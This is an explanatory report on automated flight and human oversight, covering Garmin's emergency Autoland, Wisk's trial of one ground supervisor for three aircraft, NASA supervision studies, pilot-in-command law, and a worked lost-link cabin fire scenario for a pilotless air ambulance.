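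The cockpit screens change as well, because a passenger can't read normal flight instruments. Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* describes plain labels for speed and altitude, a simplified map, a reminder to fasten seat belts and, after landing, instructions for opening the door. One message tells passengers to keep their hands and feet away from the controls. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that one of the company's biggest worries was "frantic passengers trying to do things they shouldn't do". Passengers can talk to air traffic control through a touchscreen, which keeps their hands away from the button that disconnects the autopilot. AOPA describes a video that explains what is happening and points out the large microphones shown on the touchscreens.

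The software can't detect other aircraft, or people and vehicles on the runway, and it doesn't check for notices that a runway is closed. It doesn't follow instructions from controllers, so they have to clear other traffic out of its way. If it loses the GPS signal, the airplane flies straight ahead until the signal returns. The Air Current adds that the system can't perform a go-around, which means abandoning a landing and trying again.

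This would be a serious problem on the medic's flight, where an unmarked obstacle is on the landing zone. An Autoland passenger who saw a truck on the runway could warn the controllers, but could stop the landing only by disconnecting the system, which would leave nobody flying the airplane.

A passenger also has to know that the button exists. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Emergency Autoland* advises that passengers should be briefed on the basics. *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Epic has put several buttons around the cabin of its E1000 AX. That should help a passenger who cannot reach past an unconscious pilot.

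### The first landing in a real emergency

Autoland was first used from start to finish in an emergency on December 20, 2025, but no passenger activated it. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it suddenly lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. The emergency descent system and Autoland started automatically, and the airplane flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed.

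The pilots could have taken over but chose not to. Their company's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they were dealing with cloud, mountains, ice and an unexplained loss of pressure, and that they monitored the system and were ready to fly manually if it malfunctioned. They were therefore doing much the same job as safety pilots on a demonstration flight.

Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio throughout, because Garmin had designed it for that situation. Denver7, a local television station, reported that the pilot had been incapacitated, and the operator had to correct the report. One of the pilots got through on the emergency frequency but said they could not change to another, and somebody replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to do so. On an aircraft carrying a sick infant, an automatic message that misdescribes the people aboard could send the wrong help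 to the runway. The medic would need a simple way to correct it.

The landing tested how the system chooses an airport, finds its way there in cloud and lands. It did not test strong crosswinds, which Straub said had been particularly hard to program for. The tower reported a wind of only 6 knots, with less than 5 knots across the runway. Controllers had also stopped other traffic, so the software's inability to see other aircraft did not matter.

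In King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, Garmin calls the flight the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", which does not rule out activations that pilots cancelled. Phelps, in *Mystery In-Flight Strike Leads To Autoland Activation*, describes one aboard a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas. Something hit the windshield, and Autoland then started twice on its own. Both times, it gave a ten-second warning and was then deactivated, and the pilot landed safely.

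The system should start without a command if the pilot is unconscious. On an air ambulance, a false start could take the infant to the nearest suitable runway instead of to the heart surgeon. The medic would need a way to cancel it that still left something flying the aircraft.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported one real activation. So there is no record of a passenger pressing the button in an emergency and riding the airplane to a landing. A single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. Garmin's testing, which began in 2014 and produced the first fully automatic landing in early 2016, is better evidence of reliability.

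The size of the fleet adds little to this evidence, because Autoland does nothing on an ordinary flight. It would be more useful to know how often a pilot has collapsed in an equipped airplane, including any times when nobody pressed the button and the system did not start itself.

### Why emergency software is not enough for everyday flight

Autoland can already land 2,500 airplanes, but the FAA certified it only for emergencies, so the same software would not be enough for the medic's aircraft. Straub described the loss of the pilot as a "post-catastrophic" event, after which the people aboard would probably die without Autoland. Regulators therefore accepted lower reliability than they require of the automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three independent sets of critical equipment. Straub declined to say which requirements they had relaxed.

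An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a pilot collapses on one flight in a million, and Autoland fails in one of every 100 such emergencies. Autoland's failures would cause a crash on one flight in 100 million, and it would save nearly everyone who would otherwise have died. If the same software landed an air ambulance on every flight, it would crash one flight in 100.

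The safety case for Autoland therefore doesn't apply to an aircraft that never has a pilot. Reliable Robotics, whose automated Cessna is meant for normal use, told The Air Current that its system is designed to meet both the existing standards for automatic landing and the safety requirements for small airplanes.

### What each aircraft asks of a person in an emergency

| | Flying a BlackFly | Riding in an EH216-S | Riding in an airplane with Autoland |
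| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to notice the problem | The person flying | The automation or ground staff | A passenger, or the system itself |
| What the untrained person does | Flies the aircraft down or relies on the parachute | Stays seated and follows instructions | Presses a button and leaves the controls alone |
| What happens if that person does nothing | Probably a crash, unless the automation or parachute can prevent it | The automation continues or lands | The system may start itself |
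| Preparation | A few days for customers, months in Hyde County | A safety briefing | A safety briefing |

The BlackFly requires the most from the person aboard, and it would be a poor model for the medic's flight because nobody can fly it and look after an infant at the same time. It works as an ambulance service only because the paramedic doesn't have to fly and treat a patient at the same time.

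Autoland gives the untrained person more to do than the other design that leaves the flying to software, but the job is unusually easy. A passenger can see that the pilot has collapsed and only has to press a button. Pressing it unnecessarily causes only an unplanned landing and some disruption at an airport, so a passenger who isn't sure can reasonably press it.

A button would be harder to use well on an aircraft without a pilot. People aboard may see no sign in the cabin that the software has failed, as the surveillance analysts found when their aircraft stopped avoiding enemy ships. The button would also have to start a separate system, because the software flying the aircraft would have failed.

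The emergency system would also have to land in places other than runways. The Californian company Skyryse announced in March 2026 that it would develop automatic emergency landing for helicopters (AIN, *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market*, 2026). In 2025 it had demonstrated automated touchdowns from autorotation, the unpowered descent after an engine failure in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. By June 2026, Skyryse had no certified product and no date for one.

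## Who is in command: the rules, and trials of supervisors on the ground

Suppose the medic's aircraft can save the infant only by landing somewhere the rules forbid. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues from the standards body ASTM, explains that under US law, only the pilot in command may depart from the rules in an emergency that needs immediate action. The pilot may also have to account for the decision afterwards. The company running the flight has no such power.

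The pilot in command is legally defined as the person who has final authority over the flight, has been designated as pilot in command before or during it, and holds whatever ratings the aircraft requires. The medic has no ratings, and the AI pilot is not legally a person. A company is legally a person, because the federal definition includes corporations, but it can't hold a pilot's ratings. That leaves a qualified pilot on the ground, since the definition doesn't require the pilot in command to be aboard.

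Blanks and colleagues separate *control* of an aircraft from *command* of it. Control means flying it, which an autopilot already does for much of an airline flight. Command means deciding where the flight goes, whether it continues and when to break a rule. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws the same distinction in a 2023 opinion and, they report, makes clear that "a human is always in command". On the medic's flight, the AI pilot would have control and someone on the ground would have command.

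The law has not settled how much the person in command must be able to do. Blanks and colleagues ask whether someone who can never fly the aircraft directly can still command it, and what changes when the same person commands several flights. They also ask whether a pilot in command could exercise authority in advance by choosing how the software will respond to a particular emergency. A regulator might approve such responses as part of the company's written procedures. This would work for a cabin fire on a familiar route, but it would not have helped the crew of United Airlines Flight 232, who had no procedure to follow. The power to break rules matters most in emergencies like that.

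### What the United States, Europe and China allow

The FAA has no standard set of rules for carrying passengers without a pilot aboard. A developer has to agree with the agency on which requirements its design must meet, then get separate approval to operate. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) mentions the FAA's October 2024 rule on powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly like airplanes. That rule mainly covers how pilots of these aircraft qualify and operate, so it doesn't help a company that wants to fly without a pilot.

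American rules for drones are changing faster. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects this to transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. The operating company would be mainly responsible for its flights, and the staff overseeing them would not need pilot certificates. The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds, not air taxis, but it would give the FAA experience with flights that have no traditional pilot in command. The final version was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

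European law puts any drone that carries people into its strictest category, called "certified". The regulator has to certify the aircraft and its operator, and the remote pilot needs a license if the operation requires one. The air taxi operating rules that the European Union adopted in 2024 apply to aircraft with a pilot aboard.

China already allows passenger flights without a pilot aboard. Its drone regulations, in force since January 2024, require airworthiness approval for larger pilotless aircraft and licenses for the people who control them from the ground. Two companies are approved to fly one such aircraft, the EH216-S, and use it for sightseeing trips. Sightseers are unlikely to ask ground staff to accept more risk for the sake of a patient, as someone on a medical flight might.

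### Design rules that assume a pilot

A regulator has to approve an aircraft's design before anyone can command it in service, and the design standards were written for aircraft with pilots. In *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements*, Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) went through Part 23, the US standards for small airplanes, to find every requirement that assumes a crew. About two-fifths of these requirements concern the crew's information and controls, and another fifth concern aerodynamics. An airplane has to be stable with or without a pilot, so removing the pilot changes how engineers test for the aerodynamic requirements more than it changes the requirements themselves.

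Other rules rely on the pilot to use safety equipment. One requires a fire extinguisher that the pilot can reach while seated. Cook and colleagues suggest that an aircraft without a pilot could meet the purpose of this rule with automatic fire detection and suppression, which engineers would test on the ground.

A pilot does more about a fire than use an extinguisher, though. The pilot may smell smoke before a detector registers it, switch off the equipment that is probably causing it, choose somewhere to land and tell the people in the back what is happening. On the medic's flight, replacing all this would take:

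- detectors wherever a fire could start, including around the medical equipment
- a way to put out the fire that is safe for people in a closed cabin
- software that cuts power to the faulty equipment but not to the flight computers
- a connection between the fire alarm and the choice of landing site
- an intercom to the ground, which Cook and colleagues propose for uncrewed passenger aircraft under a separate rule

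Ground tests could show that the detectors and the suppression system work, but it takes simulation and flight testing to show that the software would pick a sensible landing site with smoke in the cabin. Cook and colleagues leave open whether passengers should have an extinguisher within reach. On an air ambulance, they probably should, because the medic could learn to use it and medical oxygen makes a fire burn faster.

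Removing the pilot also changes how reliable the equipment has to be. Engineers classify each possible failure by how much harm it would do, and they may count on the pilot to reduce that harm. The worse the failure, the rarer it must be. In Cook and colleagues' example, a failure is "minor" because the pilot can deal with it, so the target is at most one per 1,000 flight hours. Without a pilot, the same failure might be "catastrophic", and the target becomes at most one per 10 million flight hours.

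In a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year, the old target would permit 100 such failures a year, and the new one would permit one a century. The designer has to make the part 10,000 times more reliable or add an automatic safeguard that does what the pilot did. The new target of one failure in 10 million hours is still less strict than the airliner target of one in a billion, because the FAA accepts more risk in small airplanes. EASA applies the airliner figure to air taxis that carry passengers over cities.

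Cook and colleagues argue that existing rules can cover aircraft without pilots, with no new rulemaking but perhaps some special conditions. Several of them work for Wisk, Reliable Robotics and Joby, which would all save time if regulators agreed. They are right that the ordinary process automatically tightens the targets when nobody relies on a pilot. But that process starts from a list of everything the aircraft must be able to do, and they acknowledge that the industry has no guidelines for checking such a list against the variety of real-world conditions. Just 20 conditions that may or may not be present, such as ice, a low battery or a closed landing site, can combine in more than a million ways.

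Pilots have often handled problems that nobody had listed in advance. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure to follow. An analysis that considers only listed failures would omit the pilots' role in those cases, and so would not show how removing pilots affects safety when unlisted failures occur.

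### Less training on the ground means better software in the air

The FAA's framework for automation links a system's reliability to its pilot's qualifications. For each task, both depend largely on which of the framework's four categories the automation belongs to.

If the medic's aircraft relies on a pilot on the ground to take over, that pilot must know how to fly it remotely and stay in practice. If nobody can take over, the supervisor may not need flying skills, but the software must handle every condition the aircraft could meet.

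The FAA says there is currently no method for deciding which of a pilot's knowledge and skills a supervisor no longer needs. The safest course for now is to require a licensed pilot with extra training, even if many of the skills turn out to be unnecessary. The FAA also wants a single company to take responsibility for the entire system, including ground stations and outside services. Otherwise, if a link failed, the aircraft maker could blame the network provider, which could in turn blame the ground station.

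### One supervisor for three aircraft

Wisk's air taxi, the Gen 6, has four passenger seats and no cockpit. The company plans to have one person on the ground supervise three aircraft. Wisk (2026) announced in July that it had tried this ratio with NASA in a simulation of controlled airspace.

The simulation linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to an air traffic control simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The aircraft flew set instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 km apart, among conventional traffic. NASA provided the controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures. Wisk's supervisors oversaw the aircraft and talked to the controllers.

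The trial lasted four days, Aerospace America reports. In some runs, an aircraft had to abandon its approach and land elsewhere, and a supervisor sometimes faced more than one emergency at once. Simultaneous emergencies are the right thing to test because, in NASA's earlier experiments, airline pilots helping one aircraft in trouble stopped working on the others.

Wisk says the simulation provides evidence that the 1:3 ratio is feasible. The team recorded how quickly supervisors answered radio calls, how long tasks waited, and how aware supervisors were of the situation. It measured workload with the NASA-TLX and the Bedford scale, on which people rate their spare capacity. But the announcement omits the results, the number of supervisors who took part, and whether they held pilot's licenses. Wisk also declined to tell Aerospace America how many flights it simulated.

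The supervisors worked for the company that needs the ratio to succeed, and they presumably knew its system well. They also knew they were in a test. A supervisor in everyday service might go months without an emergency and then have two within a minute. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) adds that Wisk did not say when testing might move from the simulator to real aircraft.

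Wisk's method for studying workload is sound in principle. Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) describes how the company's engineers first model a supervisor's sequence of tasks in software and predict when there will be too many. They redesign the work, then put people in a simulator with several virtual aircraft and record errors, reaction times, completed tasks, NASA-TLX ratings, eye movements and heart rate variability. Errors and reaction times are probably the most useful of these measures, since the Georgia Tech researchers learned little about workload from heart rate variability.

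A rough version of such a model shows why the ratio matters so much. Suppose each aircraft needs the supervisor's full attention for 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of *n* aircraft need attention at the same moment is

$$P=1-0.95^n-n(0.05)(0.95)^{n-1}$$

| Aircraft per supervisor | Chance that two or more need attention | Time per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
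| 3 | 0.7% | 26 seconds |
| 4 | 1.4% | 50 seconds |
| 10 | 8.6% | 5 minutes |

Going from three aircraft to ten makes a conflict about 12 times as likely. The real figures could be much worse, because the aircraft are not independent. For example, a thunderstorm over the Bay Area would affect all three of Wisk's simulated flights at once.

### What NASA's ground stations revealed

NASA had already studied people supervising small drones that stood in for air taxis. In *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues (2023) tested a new control display with trained operators from NASA's Langley Research Center. Six operators flew 17 simulated drone flights each, and seven flew real drones. Each operator handled only one drone at a time.

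The operators found the display easy to use but rated its messages poorly, especially those that should have explained how to fix a problem. When a drone steered itself around traffic, they couldn't tell which way it would go. False error alerts appeared on most flights, and Politowicz and colleagues warn that people who see too many start dismissing them unread. In one case, an operator did not notice a lost link between the station and the drone until after the flight, and in another case the operator noticed but was told this was normal.

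In a separate trial, a researcher controlled two aircraft at once, one real and one simulated, which introduced the risk of sending a command to the wrong one. Politowicz and colleagues recommend that the station make the operator confirm which aircraft is selected before sending any command. This would add a second or two in an emergency, but without this step a supervisor could divert an air taxi that had no problem while the medic's aircraft flew on.

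Newer work by NASA Langley and the Florida Institute of Technology suggests a limit on how many aircraft one operator can monitor. Operators looked at static mock-ups of displays for several vehicles and said that monitoring ten would badly reduce their attention. The researchers believe that going from four to ten would "fundamentally change the task", Aerospace America reports, and that operators could deal with only one problem at a time. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the presentation, took this as the first practical indication of a safe ratio of aircraft to operators. The evidence for such a ratio is weak, because it comes from opinions about still images rather than performance during a flight. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said that the number depends on what the operator has to do.

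Performance data suggest that the kind of problem matters as much as the number of aircraft. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a study in which pilots supervised four drones successfully even in complex situations. They did worse when other aircraft came too close, particularly when two appeared at once in different places. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* reports research in which communication affected workload more than the number of aircraft did. The live controllers are therefore the best feature of Wisk's simulation. A supervisor with three aircraft has to answer radio calls for all of them, and a medic who wants to talk about the infant adds another conversation.

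Handing an aircraft to a colleague would relieve an overloaded supervisor, but it also creates work. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, asked experts to talk through such handoffs for large uncrewed aircraft. The colleague has to learn where the aircraft is, what has gone wrong, what the controllers have been told and, on an ambulance flight, how long the patient can wait.

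Good displays and a low ratio would not make monitoring perfect. Neogi and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania State University computer model of a delivery service in which five electric drones made 60 flights in a day. One drone had a failing battery and would run out of energy mid-flight unless somebody caught the problem. The researchers tried several ways of sharing information and scheduling checks, and none caught every real problem without false alarms. Checks were skipped when other work piled up. The model contained no real people, but this pattern is believable because a skipped check usually has no consequences and nobody notices it.

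Neogi and colleagues attribute the need for this checking to a mismatch between authority and responsibility. If software has the authority to fly and a person is responsible for the result, the person has to watch the software. Giving that person three aircraft triples what they have to watch without giving them more control over each one. It also makes them more likely to become the moral crumple zone, the person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

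### A lost link during a cabin fire

A supervisor can help only while the data link works. Suppose the medic's aircraft is eight minutes from the hospital that has the heart surgeon when an electrical fault starts a small fire behind a cabin panel and cuts the link. The company has a surveyed landing site three minutes away. The table covers the case where the AI pilot still works and the cabin has a smoke detector and a "land now" button.

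| | What they know | What they can still do | What they can't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground supervisor | The aircraft's last position and its planned route | Call air traffic control and the hospital, try a backup link, hand off other aircraft | See the fire alarm or command the aircraft |
| AI pilot | Its position, battery level, smoke alarm and stored landing sites | Divert, avoid hazards that it detects, land | Ask the supervisor for a decision |
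| Medic | Where the smoke is and how the infant is doing | Press the button, use an extinguisher, protect the infant | Fly the aircraft |

The software first has to determine whether the link is lost or only briefly interrupted. If it waits 30 seconds, an aircraft flying at 60 m/s covers 1.8 km. That delay is reasonable when nothing else is wrong, because diverting at every gap in coverage would be disruptive, but the software should not wait if a smoke alarm is sounding.

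Next, the plan for a lost link conflicts with the plan for a fire. After losing its link, an aircraft normally follows a route that the supervisor and controllers already know, so that they can keep other traffic away. Here that would mean flying another eight minutes to the hospital, but with a fire aboard the aircraft should land within three. The designer has to decide in advance that fire takes priority, and the supervisor needs to have the same priorities to work out where the aircraft might be heading.

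The supervisor doesn't know about the fire, however. One way to alert people on the ground is through the transponder, which identifies an aircraft on controllers' radar. In the United States, code 7400 means a lost link and 7700 means an emergency, but a transponder can send only one code at a time. The emergency code would be more useful here, since the supervisor can already tell from the frozen screen that the link is lost and can phone the controllers about it.

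A separate voice radio with its own battery would help even more. The medic could report the smoke and ask about the landing site. The supervisor could not send the aircraft a command directly, but could ask the medic to send one by pressing a button. This would give the supervisor some command of the flight through a person who can't fly, but only if the medic has a hand free and the cabin controls cover the decision they need to make.

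Suppose smoke fills the cabin and the only place to land in time is a park where landing is illegal. The pilot in command could authorize the landing but has no link to the aircraft, and the medic can ask for it but has no legal authority. The AI pilot can land there only if somebody approved that choice beforehand. Neogi and colleagues warn that designers should not count on a pilot to fix a fault if the pilot lacks the time, awareness or skill to respond. A supervisor without a link can't respond either, so the approval has to be in place before takeoff.

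The same three-minute landing would be much harder if the failure were on the ground. A power cut at the ground station could disconnect the supervisor from all three aircraft at once. The AI pilots would then start three diversions, possibly toward the same landing site, with nobody able to coordinate them. A backup station with its own power and network is therefore as important as a backup computer on the aircraft.

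### Should somebody aboard be able to fly?

Wisk argues for ground supervision mainly as a way to cut costs. Annie Cheng, who manages the company's operations program, told Aerospace America that not requiring one pilot for each aircraft lowers operating costs. One supervisor would replace three pilots and free three seats. NASA is studying the idea for related reasons. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) lists them as growing demand for cargo flights, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots.

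A supervisor on the ground could also make the flight safer, because they can specialize in supervising, ask colleagues for help, and concentrate on the flight while the medic looks after the infant. If the automation flies more reliably than a tired pilot, the people aboard are safer. Wisk, which belongs to Boeing, has designed its aircraft without a place for a pilot, so it has a great deal to lose if regulators disagree with this argument.

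A specialist quoted in Aerospace America's *Remote piloting through crowded skies looms large for air taxi developers* accepts the economics but doubts the timetable. She points out that many companies have flown their demonstrations in controlled airspace with few other airplanes nearby. NASA also describes a Reliable Robotics flight that a remote pilot directed from more than 50 miles away, but that airplane carried a safety pilot, which Wisk's passengers would not have.

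Mark Groden, the founder of Skyryse, wants to keep a capable human aboard. In *Skynet won’t solve aviation’s problems, humans will* (Groden, 2025), he argues that passenger aircraft already have people in them, so designers should use those people's judgment. Nearly everybody can drive, so self-driving cars save money by removing the driver. Flying is expensive because few people can do it, so he would simplify the controls until anyone who can drive a car can fly safely. He says this would give "similar cost benefits" while leaving somebody aboard to make the decisions. He accepts remote operation for dangerous missions without passengers, such as firefighting.

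Skyryse sells the simplified controls that Groden recommends. His argument is strongest when the data link is lost, because a capable person aboard can change the landing site without it. It is weaker when a fire damages the flight computer, because the simplified controls depend on that computer, and the studies of beginners did not include any failures. An ambulance could carry another person to fly it while the medic looks after the infant, but that person would take up a seat and need to stay in practice, which would bring back most of the cost of a pilot.

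Pilots' unions go further and oppose removing even one of the two pilots from an airliner. The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents airline pilots in the United States and Canada, argues that two pilots check each other's work and share the load in an emergency. It objects that a pilot on the ground depends on a link that can fail or be attacked, and can't sense what a pilot aboard would. NASA's crew-size study supports the argument about workload, and the lost-link example supports the concern about relying on a link. Unions also exist to protect their members' jobs, and their campaign is about large airliners designed for two pilots. Their arguments apply less directly to a small aircraft designed to fly itself, particularly if the alternative for the infant is an ambulance slowed by traffic.

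In the World Economic Forum article, Eding Yi, an academic advisor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that software's ability to make a decision doesn't give it the right to do so. Yi wants regulators and operators to define which decisions software may make alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency and have people review later. Yi also says the aircraft should record the information available for each decision, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. Yi isn't selling a product in the article, though people who write governance frameworks have an interest in regulators adopting them.

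For the medic's aircraft, such limits might look like this:

| Decision | Who may make it |
| --- | --- |
| Steer around an obstacle | The AI pilot alone |
| Change to another hospital | The AI pilot proposes, and the medic and supervisor confirm |
| Land at a site where the sensors can't confirm that the ground is clear | The AI pilot proposes, and the supervisor confirms |
| Land at the nearest surveyed site during a fire | The AI pilot alone, with a review afterwards |
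| Land where the rules forbid it during a fire | The AI pilot, only under conditions that the regulator approved in advance |

Each confirmation also needs a time limit and a default action. If the supervisor is busy with another aircraft and doesn't answer, the AI pilot might hold for two minutes and then go to a surveyed site that its sensors show is clear. The hold may need to be shorter if the battery is low or the infant is getting worse. Yi notes that a person can be formally responsible for a decision without the time, information or technical means to control it. A company could check for this before approving a route by measuring how long supervisors take to answer when all three aircraft are in trouble. If they usually take longer than the time limit, the aircraft will usually act without their answer, and the regulator should judge it as though the AI pilot had the authority to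 decide alone.
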